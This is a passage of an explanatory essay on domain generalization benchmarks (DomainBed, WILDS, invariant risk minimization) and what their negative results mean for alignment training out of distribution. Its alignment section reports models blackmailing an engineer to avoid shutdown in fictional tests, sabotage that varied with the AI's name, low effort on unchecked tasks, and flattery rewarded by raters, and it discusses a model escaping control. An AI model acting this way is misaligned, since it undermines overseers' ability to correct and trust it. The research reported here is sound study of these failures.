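# What domain generalization's negative results imply for controlling alignment out of distribution

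## What is domain generalization, and why does it matter for alignment?

Domain generalization is a branch of machine learning that studies how to train a model on some kinds of data so that it also works on others. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one style of drawing or one kind of conversation. Researchers train a model on labelled examples from several domains, then test it on a domain they kept out of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, credit Gilles Blanchard and colleagues with posing the problem in 2011. They also list the practical failures that motivate it: driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light or weather, and medical systems that do not transfer to hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data.

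Companies that train language models face a problem of the same form. They train a model to behave well in situations they can set up, but the model is later used in others. Researchers call data out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in distribution (ID) when it comes from the same one. Alignment is the effort to give AI systems the values and behaviour their developers intend. Much current work on it depends on the claim that developers can steer how trained behaviour carries over to OOD data.

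### The formal setting

The training domains, called source domains, are numbered from 1 to d_tr. Each domain d supplies a dataset of pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is its label, drawn independently from a joint distribution P(X^d, Y^d). The target is one further domain. The definition in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of the field, requires that the target distribution differ from every source distribution and that the developer have no access to the target during training.

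A predictor f takes an input and returns a label. We can split it into two parts, f = w∘φ. The featurizer φ turns the raw input into an internal representation, and the classifier w turns that representation into a label. Many domain generalization methods try to make φ drop whatever differs between domains and keep whatever stays the same.

The baseline is standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all n training examples and looks for the f that minimizes the average error,

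(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

where ℓ measures the error on one example. Which domain an example came from plays no part. The usual justification is that the average over a large sample approximates the expected error on new examples from the same distribution. For a target with a different distribution that justification lapses.

Domain adaptation and transfer learning are related problems, but they are easier because the developer has data from the target domain. In domain adaptation, as *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines the term, the developer has target inputs, usually without labels. In transfer learning, the developer has labelled target examples. Suppose a company wants to sell a diagnostic model to a new hospital. If the hospital sends scans without diagnoses, the company is doing domain adaptation. If it sends scans with diagnoses, the company is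 doing transfer learning. If it sends nothing until the model is installed, the company is doing domain generalization.

Without data from the target domain, a developer has to assume that something stays the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat this as central to the problem. They say that every method assumes some invariance, a relation between inputs and labels that holds in all the domains, and that no one can test this assumption on source data alone. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give one exact definition of invariance. A representation φ is invariant if the expected label given the representation, E[Y | φ(X) = h], is the same in every domain for every value h that the domains share. They also set the demanding goal of minimizing the error in the worst of a large family of possible domains, most of which nobody has observed.

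Their example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background, and it then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the source domains but not reliably in the target. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable, but standard training discards this information by pooling the two sets.

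### A worked example: Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the cow problem into a small artificial task, Colored MNIST, whose numbers you can check by hand. They started with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and changed each image in three steps.

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. From here on, the shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time.
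3. Colour the image red or green to match the final label, but with a chance of a mismatch that depends on the domain: 0.2 in one source domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the target.

Shape is therefore the invariant feature and colour is the spurious one. The table shows the accuracy of a rule that uses only shape or only colour, with source domains of equal size.

| Rule | Source with 20% mismatch | Source with 10% mismatch | Sources pooled | Target |
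|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Even a learner that combines the two cues as accurately as possible gets no protection from shape. The reason is easiest to see in the simplified version in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), which replaces each image with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The learner has to choose between the cues only when they disagree. Overall, shape is right with odds of 3 to 1 (0.75 against 0.25), and colour, over the pooled sources, is right with odds of about 5.7 to 1 (0.85 against 0.15). Since the two kinds of noise are independent, the odds that colour is the correct one when they disagree are 5.7 to 3, a probability of about 65%. Even in the source where colour is weaker, its odds are 4 to 1, which is still better than shape's. The most accurate rule is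 therefore to follow colour every time and use shape only to adjust the model's confidence.

Standard training minimizes error on the source domains, so it learns to rely on colour. In the experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, a network with standard training scored 87.4% on the source domains and 17.1% on the target, where chance is 50%. (No rule has an expected accuracy above 85% on fresh source data, so the network presumably also memorized some training images.) A network trained and tested on greyscale images scored 73.5% on the source domains and 73.0% on the target. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the experiment with their own implementation, standard training scored 10.0% on the target, which is the accuracy expected from relying on colour alone.

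As the middle of the table shows, the rule that still works in the target is ten points less accurate than the colour rule on the sources. Any validation score computed on pooled source data will therefore rank the colour rule first, and more data of the same kind will only make that ranking more certain. The only sign of the problem in the source data is that colour's reliability moves from 80% to 90% while shape's stays at 75%. To act on that sign, a developer has to assume that a feature whose reliability varied a little between the sources may vary a great deal in the target, and that a feature whose reliability stayed fixed will remain so. The source data doesn't rule out a target where colour still predicts the label in the same way and shape's relationship to the label reverses.

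The failure also depends on which domains are the sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rotated the roles, so in some runs the domain with reversed colour was a source and one of the others was the target. In one run, colour and label were mismatched in 20% of one source and 90% of the other. Colour therefore agreed with the label in only 45% of the pooled data, which made it useless as a predictor. Standard training relied on shape instead and scored about 73% on the unseen domain. This improvement came from including a source domain that reversed the usual link between colour and label, with no change to the algorithm.

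Specialized methods aim to get that result without such a domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of these methods with standard training on seven datasets, and none beat it by more than one point on average.

### The alignment version of the problem

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then apply alignment fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the behaviour they want or on rewards for it. Someone can only write these examples or assign these rewards if they can tell good behaviour from bad. Developers therefore train the model on cases they can check, but deploy it on a much wider range of cases.

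Training cannot cover some of the target domain because no one can judge the results there. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that hardly seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual work and writing, which a program cannot grade. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it is what we would expect to see if training on checkable tasks had taught models to try harder when their work can be checked.

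Other parts of the target do not exist yet or are too dangerous to test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this challenge "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer can train and test a model on inputs where bad behaviour does limited harm. But the most important behaviour is what a very capable model does when it has a real opportunity to escape human control, and testing that risks letting it escape. Nor can anyone collect data on how models much more intelligent than today's will act, or train on thousands of examples of a task that takes months. Carlsmith adds that fewer tests are safe as models grow more capable, because a stronger model has dangerous options in more situations. He does not conclude that the task is hopeless. People are rightly confident that a close friend would not kill them, although the friend has never had the chance, and a model only has to behave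 safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has documented a case in which the target domain differed from the source domains. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced Claude's behaviour mainly to a gap in what its training covered. Nearly all of the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless consisted of chat with a user, without tools, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own as an agent with tools. Chat data had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. They also found that in one such scenario, about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct had come to depend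 partly on the name, which has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong.

An agent's work can differ from a chat more than people expect. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) compare a typical test question with what an agent inside a company might receive. The test question tells a model in three paragraphs that it faces replacement and asks whether it would copy itself. The agent might instead receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office gossip, and, somewhere among them, an email about tomorrow's model update. It has to notice the opportunity to copy itself on its own, and it has tools to act on it. They focus mainly on safety testing, but they argue that alignment training also relies on responses to short descriptions generalizing to conduct in real settings. They call their evidence preliminary and the question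 open.

With these cases in hand, the vocabulary of domain generalization carries over as follows.

| Term | In Colored MNIST | In alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source domains | Digits whose colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time | Conversations and tasks where the developer can check behaviour |
| Target | Digits whose colour matches 10% of the time | Situations the developer cannot check, cannot safely stage or has no example of |
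| Label | 0 or 1 | The behaviour the developer wants |
| Standard training | Minimizing average error on the pooled images | Alignment fine-tuning on pooled examples or rewards |
| Spurious feature | Colour | A cue that accompanies good behaviour only in training, such as the chat format or a rater's approval |
| Invariance | The link between shape and label | The reason that makes the behaviour right in both places |

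The analogy is loose in places, since a language model has already been trained on a vast range of text before alignment fine-tuning, and "the behaviour the developer wants" is much vaguer than a binary label. But it is close enough to state the problem. If a rater's approval predicts reward better than honesty does, because raters sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood, then fine-tuning has the same problem as standard training on Colored MNIST, and the better it maximizes reward, the more weight the model puts on approval.

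### The claim that developers can control the carry-over

Several research groups now hold that developers can influence how a model generalizes without data from the target domain. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue that examples of good behaviour leave open how a model should extend them, and that developers can close this gap with midtraining, an additional stage in which the model reads documents explaining the principles behind the behaviour before it sees the examples. In a toy demonstration, they gave two copies of a small model different explanations for the same taste in cheese, one based on affordability and the other on a liking for American things, and then fine-tuned both on identical chats about cheese. On subjects the chats never covered, each copy leaned towards the value in its own documents. They write that the method "can control which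 value a model learns from ambiguous demonstration data". Others dispute how far this control extends. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting fine-tuning data could defeat it, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported early negative results on realistic chat and agent evaluations.

A method that uses no target data can still rely heavily on target information, which is anything a developer knows or uses about the target, from labelled examples to a description of the failure they expect. The developers in the cheese experiment, for example, used no examples from art or politics, but they knew which value they wanted to see there and wrote it down.

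Many alignment proposals require a model trained on one kind of case to behave well on another, without explaining why it would. The alignment researcher Leo Gao calls this magic OOD generalization. Gao argues that a good proposal avoids this step, makes a strong case that it relies on it less than competing proposals do, or tests it empirically until researchers understand it deeply. Training on human feedback has such a step, because raters can only reward what they can judge. So does training one model to explain another's internal states, because developers can train the explainer only on questions whose answers they can verify, but want to use it on questions whose answers they can't.

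Gao's wording of the principle allows a step that has survived serious testing. An outright ban would be too strict, because large neural networks handle new inputs in many ways that nobody can fully explain, and someone who had refused to count on this would have predicted that language models would not work. There is also a reason to be stricter about values than about skills. When a model has a bad habit in arithmetic, its code fails and exposes the habit, but no similar failure corrects a model that has learned to flatter people.

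Daniel Tan's *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* is a research agenda for the testing that Gao asks for. Tan assumes that no one will ever train a language model on all the contexts it will meet in use, and adds that some kinds of misconduct, such as scheming, are hard to select against by watching behaviour. Tan therefore asks which policy a model tends to learn when several achieve a similar training loss. Tan calls this tendency a generalization propensity, and avoids the established term "inductive bias" because work under that name usually concerns much lower-level properties than scheming. To measure a propensity, a researcher pairs a narrow training signal with a test for a broad trait. Tan's main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow flawed task begins to behave harmfully more broadly. The researcher then changes the training, for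 instance by filtering the pretraining data, and checks whether the trait changes too. Tan's stated aims are to find all the factors that drive generalization and to control it by intervening on them.

Colored MNIST tests a different question from Tan's. There, colour predicts the training labels ten points more accurately than shape, so the training objective favours the wrong rule. In the cheese experiment, both values fit the chats equally well, so a developer can favour one without making the model fit the training data worse. A method that can choose between two equally good fits may still fail when the training signal favours the wrong rule, as it does when raters reward flattery.

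## What happened when the methods were compared under equal conditions?

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty domain generalization methods, usually reporting that the new method beat older ones. Those results were hard to compare because the papers used different datasets, neural networks, and procedures for choosing hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that are fixed before training). Some papers left out that procedure, so readers could not rule out that the researchers had chosen hyperparameters using the test data.

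Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a software testbed called DomainBed to run the methods under the same conditions. The first version of their results, from July 2020, covers nine algorithms and 45,900 trained networks, and the 2021 conference version covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks. The DomainBed numbers below come from the first version unless otherwise noted.

### What DomainBed compared

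All seven datasets are image classification tasks. Each domain serves in turn as the target, with the others as sources. The last column shows the accuracy of standard training, averaged over the targets.

| Dataset | Domains | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three rates of mismatch between colour and label | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | Digits at six angles, from 0° to 75° | 98.0% |
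| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 77.4% |
| PACS | Photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches | 85.7% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images and ordinary photos | 67.5% |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras in four locations | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to quick drawings | 41.2% |

The eight competitors of standard training fall into five families:

- Reweighting: Group DRO gives more weight during training to the source domains with larger errors.
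- Blending: Mixup trains on mixtures of two examples from different domains, with their labels mixed in the same proportion.
- Meta-learning: MLDG practises moving between source domains during training, so that the model learns how to generalize from one to another.
- Feature matching: CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN push the featurizer to produce features with the same distribution in every source domain. They differ mainly in how they measure the mismatch.
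- Invariant prediction: invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is the best one in every source domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and each target, and trained a network with each setting. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits. Many papers repeat only the training run, so their error bars leave out the variation from the hyperparameter search. On the five datasets that aren't made from MNIST digits, every algorithm started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and used the same data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes).

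### Choosing one network out of twenty

A search over 20 settings produces 20 networks, and the researcher must pick one. In ordinary machine learning, the researcher would pick the network that scores best on held-out data from the target distribution, but in domain generalization no such data is available. Any selection rule must therefore assume something about how the target relates to the sources. DomainBed includes three rules.

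Source-domain validation holds back a fifth of each source domain, pools these parts, and picks the network with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that target examples follow a distribution similar to that of the source examples.

Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each source domain in turn, trains the model on the others, and scores it on the held-out domain. The researcher picks the hyperparameters with the best average score and retrains on all the source domains. This assumes that the source and target domains come from the same distribution over domains, so that a held-out source domain is a fair substitute for the target.

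Oracle selection picks the network with the best accuracy on labelled data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark an algorithm, but they include it to see how much a better selection rule could gain. They allow only one evaluation on this data per hyperparameter setting, at the end of training.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" recommends that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to select its model, because the algorithm is incomplete without a selection method. It also recommends that anyone who reports results from oracle selection label them as such and limit access to the target data.

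### The scores

The table gives the accuracy of each algorithm averaged over the seven datasets.

| Algorithm | Source-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
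| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

Under source-domain validation, the best method, CORAL, beats standard training by 0.2 points, and six of the eight methods score below standard training. The largest lead in the table is 0.9 points, for MMD under leave-one-domain-out validation. Changing only the selection rule has a larger effect, raising standard training's score by 5.1 points, from 63.8 to 68.9.

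The conference version has the same pattern, with slightly different numbers. Under source-domain validation, standard training averages 66.6 and CORAL, again the best method, averages 67.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over standard training. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, the rule that gave the lowest scores overall, CORAL scores 65.0 and standard training 63.2. This lead of 1.8 points is modest, but it contradicts their statement that no method gains more than one point under any selection rule.

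RSC's published gain on PACS disappeared under equal conditions. RSC, one of the algorithms added for the conference version, trains a network while suppressing the features it relies on most. Its published accuracy was 87.8%, but in DomainBed it scored 85.2%, compared with 85.5% for standard training.

### What happened on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST was built to showcase IRM, and IRM's average score on it in DomainBed depends heavily on the selection rule. Under source-domain validation, IRM scores 51.8 and standard training 52.0. Under oracle selection, IRM scores 70.2 and standard training 58.5.

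| Colour mismatch in the target | Standard, source validation | IRM, source validation | Standard, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.7 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 20% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

In the first two rows, the domain with reversed colour is among the sources, so every algorithm learns shape. The problem is hard only in the last row, where that domain is the target. There, IRM scores 10.1% with source-domain validation and 65.2% with selection on target data, from the same 20 training runs. Some of those runs produced networks that relied mostly on shape, but source-domain validation did not select them because following colour scores higher on the sources.

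IRM reached 65.2% accuracy with oracle selection but only 10.1% without it, which is no better than following colour. Oracle selection without IRM reached 30.0%. The gain therefore needed both the method and the target information. Choosing one network out of twenty conveys at most log₂ 20 bits, or about 4.3, yet it raised IRM's accuracy by 55 points. Reporting only the 65.2%, without saying how the network was selected, would make IRM look like a solution to the problem.

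IRM's advantage under oracle selection is also limited to this dataset. On the other six, IRM averages 69.0 and standard training 70.7 in the same table.

On Colored MNIST, leave-one-domain-out validation, which tests each candidate on a domain absent from its training, gave worse results than source-domain validation. The accuracy of standard training fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. There are only two source domains, so leaving one out means training on a single domain, which can't show that colour is unstable. Suppose colour mismatches the label in 20% of one source's images and 90% of the other's. A network trained on the first source learns to follow colour and scores 10% on the second, while one trained on the second learns the reverse and scores 20% on the first. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so the rule selects it. Several algorithms ended up close to 50% on targets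 where they had scored above 70% under source-domain validation. Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.2 points that standard training loses on average across datasets under leave-one-domain-out validation.

### Why standard training did so well

In the first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper, standard training beat the best previously published result on all four datasets where they made the comparison. On Office-Home, for example, its accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the earlier result. They suspect this was because they used a larger network than most earlier papers, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, all the digits instead of a subset of 1,000.

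Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured two of these for the conference version. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a larger network, ResNet-50, raised the accuracy of standard training by 3.7 points, about four times the advantage of the best specialized method. Data augmentation added 0.5 points, though the pretrained networks had already seen augmented images, which may hide part of its benefit. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they hypothesize that the accuracy of such networks on new domains depends mainly on their original accuracy on ImageNet.

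The specialized methods tied with standard training partly because of how their hyperparameters were chosen. Most of these methods add a penalty to the training objective, and when the penalty's weight is near zero, the method is almost the same as standard training. If source-domain validation favours such weights, DomainBed is in effect comparing standard training with itself. Its results therefore measure each method together with a selection rule, and don't show how well the method could do if someone knew the right weight. On Colored MNIST, methods could do much better with the right weight.

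Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that their claim does not refute earlier work, since some of the methods might beat standard training with stronger implementations. They argue that a broad statement such as "this algorithm does not outperform standard training" can't be proved, because it names no exact experimental setting. They show that the gains are absent in their setting and leave readers to judge whether that setting is relevant. They also doubt that some of the datasets are realistic.

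They explain the overall pattern by arguing that every method relies on an untestable assumption, including standard training, which assumes that the target follows the same distribution as the sources. How well a method does depends on whether its assumption fits the problem. They compare these assumptions to scientific theories such as Newton's gravitation, which can survive attempts to refute them but can never be proved. On this view, there is no reason to expect one method to win on seven unrelated datasets, and methods that tie on average could still produce real gains on particular problems. But developers can benefit from those gains only if they know beforehand which kind of problem they have.

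### Shifts from real applications

DomainBed's targets are often artificial, such as sketches for a model trained on photos. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembled ten datasets from real applications, including tumour detection in a new hospital, animal recognition from new wildlife cameras and code completion in new software repositories. It compared standard training with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. Standard training did best on eight of the ten datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. When models had to identify a genetic change from images of cells, standard training reached 29.9% accuracy and IRM reached 8.2%.

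These targets were difficult, but a better model was possible. In wheat detection, a model given standard training on European fields scored 49.6% on North American ones. When Koh and colleagues added some North American images to the training set, the score rose to 63.3%. None of the specialized methods closed gaps like this.

The clear exception was CivilComments, a test of detecting toxic online comments that is scored by worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the demographic group where it does worst. Standard training scored 56.0% and Group DRO 70.0%. But the groups in this test are all annotated in the training data, so the developer knows which groups will count and can give the weakest one more weight. That knowledge is a form of target information. CORAL and IRM also gained about ten points each on this dataset, which Koh and colleagues attribute to their own implementation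 showing the model more examples from the minority groups. CORAL also beat standard training on wildlife camera images, by 1.8 points.

Koh and colleagues selected their models with a validation set made of domains that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, such as a third group of cameras. This worked at least as well as validation on the source distribution, whereas in DomainBed the rule that holds out whole domains did worse than source validation. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. The camera dataset has 323 domains, so setting some aside removes little training data, and those set aside resemble the target about as much as the training cameras do. Colored MNIST has only two source domains, so leaving one out removes half the training data and all the evidence that colour is unstable.

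The comparison included only three specialized methods, two of which were originally designed for other problems. This is one reason Koh and colleagues remained optimistic about future methods.

### Target information in the starting weights

DomainBed guards against oracle selection, but its networks start from weights trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet. If the target domain also consists of photographs of everyday objects, the network has already been trained on very similar labeled images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, treat this as a leak of target information.

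One experiment trained the same network in two ways to test whether its success on the target domain came from the source domains. Fine-tuning updates all the weights on the source domains. Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only its last layer, so it learns much less from the sources. If success on the target came from the sources, fine-tuning should win clearly. On Office-Home, linear probing won, with 67.9% against 65.5%. Within PACS, the outcome depended on the target. Probing scored 97.7% on photos and fine-tuning 97.4%, but on sketches probing scored 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%. The network therefore needed the source domains for sketches but hardly at all for photos. By a standard statistical measure of distance between image collections, the sketches are about twice as far from ImageNet as the photos are.

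When Yu and colleagues switched to self-supervised weights, which are trained on unlabeled images, the advantage of linear probing disappeared. They take this as a sign that the leak is smaller with these weights. It could also mean that self-supervised features are harder for a single linear layer to use, so this step of the argument is weaker than the first.

They then re-ran ten algorithms on five datasets with self-supervised weights. On the two largest datasets, they also used two target domains for each trained model. Using more than one target addresses oracle selection, because one set of hyperparameters is harder to fit to several targets at once. In one test on NICO++, a collection of photographs with different backgrounds, selecting on a single target inflated accuracy by 1.26 points, compared with 0.72 points when selecting on three together.

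The ranking changed a good deal. With self-supervised ResNet-50 weights, RSC rose from seventh place to second, while Fishr fell from third to eighth. Two of DomainBed's algorithms now beat standard training by more than a point, RSC by 2.2 and CORAL by 2.1. With a vision transformer, those leads shrank to 0.2 and 0.1, so they seem to depend on the network.

SWAD came first every time. It averages a network's weights over many training steps to reach a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. It beat standard training by 3.3 points with the original weights, 3.3 with the self-supervised ResNet-50 and 2.0 with the transformer. These gains exceed the one-point limit, although SWAD does not search for features that stay the same across domains.

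For the new protocol, Yu and colleagues ran one search of ten hyperparameter settings per case, whereas DomainBed ran three independent searches of twenty, so their rankings depend more on chance. They accept that a developer who only wants the highest accuracy should use the strongest pretrained weights available, but they object to crediting the algorithm for accuracy that comes from the weights.

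### Comparisons from 2026

Papers that propose new methods still report gains of several points, but these can shrink when someone else runs the code. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published accuracies on Terra Incognita next to reproduced ones. IB-ERM, a variant of standard training, fell from 56.4% as published to 50.3% when reproduced, while standard training rose from 46.1% to 49.0%, which cut IB-ERM's lead from 10.3 points to 1.3. A different selection rule could explain much of the drop, since oracle selection alone raises standard training on this dataset from 46.1% to 53.0% in DomainBed's conference version.

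How much a gain means also depends on the strength of the baseline. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), IRM and standard training score within half a point of each other on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, and the paper's new method gains between 2.1 and 4.2 points. All the methods use a frozen pretrained network, which isolates the effect of the training objective. But it also lowers the baseline. Standard training scores 62.2% on PACS, more than 20 points below its score in DomainBed, and a gain over that baseline may not hold under full fine-tuning.

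When methods are compared on only a few datasets, it is hard to show that one is worse, even if it loses on all of them. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 384 runs in which a specialized method trailed standard training on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The exact test still gave p = 0.125. Four datasets allow only 16 patterns of wins and losses, so this is the lowest p-value a two-sided test of this kind can give. "No significant difference" on a handful of datasets is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

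The largest challenge to the negative result comes from *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), although the paper presents its findings as confirming that result. The study trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video with sound, and selected models by source-domain validation. It concludes that specialized methods offer only marginal gains, but its tables are more favorable to them. In diagnosing motor faults, a method called MOOSA scored 78.2% and standard training 69.9%. MOOSA and two other methods, CMRF and JAT, each had higher average accuracy than standard training in all ten of the study's comparisons with several source domains.

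Their other conclusion, that no method is consistently the best, does hold. MBCD led on several of the kitchen-video comparisons but came last on motor faults, below standard training. It is also unclear how much of the gains is specific to new domains, because several of these methods change how a network combines its inputs, which could raise accuracy on familiar domains too.

The largest re-run so far again used a single kind of input, motion-sensor data from phones. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) reports 410,400 experiments in which a model had to identify what a phone's owner was doing, such as walking or climbing stairs. The models were tested on a different dataset or with the phone in a different position on the body. Across four architectures, none of the twelve other training objectives was significantly better overall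 than standard training. The closest was ERM++, a more carefully tuned form of standard training, with a gain of 0.8 points across datasets.

Results improved when Napoli and Borin varied the starting weights and the architecture as well as the objective. One architectural change, which lets the network adjust its filters to each input, gained 1.4 points across datasets on its own. The best combinations gained 2.9 points across datasets and 4.9 across phone positions. The gains of the best combinations may be overstated, because Napoli and Borin ranked all 260 by accuracy on the target. Picking the best ones this way is a mild form of oracle selection, even though source-domain validation had chosen the hyperparameters within each combination. Still, the same architectural change appears in 19 of the 20 best combinations across the two settings, which is unlikely to be chance.

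Napoli and Borin also measured how much improvement was lost by using source-domain validation to choose when to stop training. They saved the network every 100 steps during each run and compared the version that validation picked with the one that did best on the target. For their fullest combinations, source-domain validation recovered 53% of the available gain across datasets and only 26% across phone positions. Across phone positions, they had already trained networks that achieved the remaining gain, roughly three quarters of the total, but could not identify them from the source data.

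## Why did methods that look for invariant features fail?

Suppose every photograph in the source data shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A rule that classifies the animal and a rule that classifies the background give the same answer on every source example, but opposite answers for a cow on sand. More photographs of these two kinds cannot distinguish the rules. Choosing between them requires an added assumption, such as that shape will stay linked to the label while background may not.

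Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, prove a general version of this point. Their result covers any set of more than two candidate rules that assign one of two labels to each of infinitely many possible inputs. For any number M, however large, there are M training inputs from which no algorithm can recover every rule in the set. With only two labels, at least two of any three rules agree on a given input. Three rules form only three pairs, so some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the training set consists of M of those inputs, the algorithm receives the same data whichever rule of the pair is correct, and its answer is wrong for at least one of them.

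This theorem covers a demanding case, in which the learner must answer correctly on every input and an adversary chooses the training set. Guarantees become possible when we specify how the training inputs relate to the rest. Yang and colleagues cite a result about finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time. If the correct rule is an automaton with at most q states, the labels of all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine it for strings of every length. This guarantee depends on the limit on states and on training with short strings first, so it doesn't automatically carry over to other orderings, such as from easy problems to hard ones.

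Methods that look for invariant features add the assumption of an invariance. They can fail in three ways:

- False assumption: the relation that the method looks for does not hold in the target, or does not help there.
- Failed identification: a useful invariant relation exists, but other relations look equally stable in the source data.
- Failed optimization: the source data and the assumption together single out the right relation, but training, or the choice among trained models, ends somewhere else.

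### The objective of invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the method whose failures researchers have analysed most closely. If φ is the featurizer, w the classifier on top of it and R_d the average error in domain d, the objective is

minimize Σ_d R_d(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every source domain d, no other classifier on top of φ has a lower R_d than w.

A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what the constraint does. The input X₁ causes Y, and Y causes the input X₂:

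- X₁ = noise with variance s
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance s
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The two source domains have s = 10 and s = 20. The best linear predictor from both inputs puts weight 1/(s + 1) on X₁ and s/(s + 1) on X₂.

| Inputs used | Best weights, s = 10 | Best weights, s = 20 | Mean squared error in the two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

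Only the predictor that uses X₁ alone has the same weight in both domains, so IRM selects it even though its error is more than ten times as large. Ignoring X₂ helps if something disturbs it in the target domain, such as a broken sensor that always reports one million. If X₂ stays reliable, ignoring it only makes the predictions much less accurate.

The constraint is hard to enforce because checking a single φ requires solving a separate optimization problem in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a practical version in four steps.

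1. Replace the constraint with a penalty, weighted by a number λ, on how far w is from the best classifier in each domain.
2. Base the penalty on a gradient. The obvious alternative is the squared difference between w and the domain's best classifier, but it breaks down in the regression problem. As φ shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight on X₂, so the penalty jumps exactly at the solution they want. The gradient of the error with respect to w has no such jump.
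3. Fix w. Shrinking φ and enlarging w by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged, so training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by rescaling.
4. Set w to the single number 1, so that φ outputs the prediction itself. They prove that this loses nothing when the predictor is linear.

The result, known as IRMv1, is

minimize Σ_d [ R_d(φ) + λ · |∇_w R_d(w·φ)|² ] over φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

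For the usual error measures, a domain's penalty is zero when multiplying all predictions by a common factor would not reduce the error there.

### Too few domains to identify the invariance

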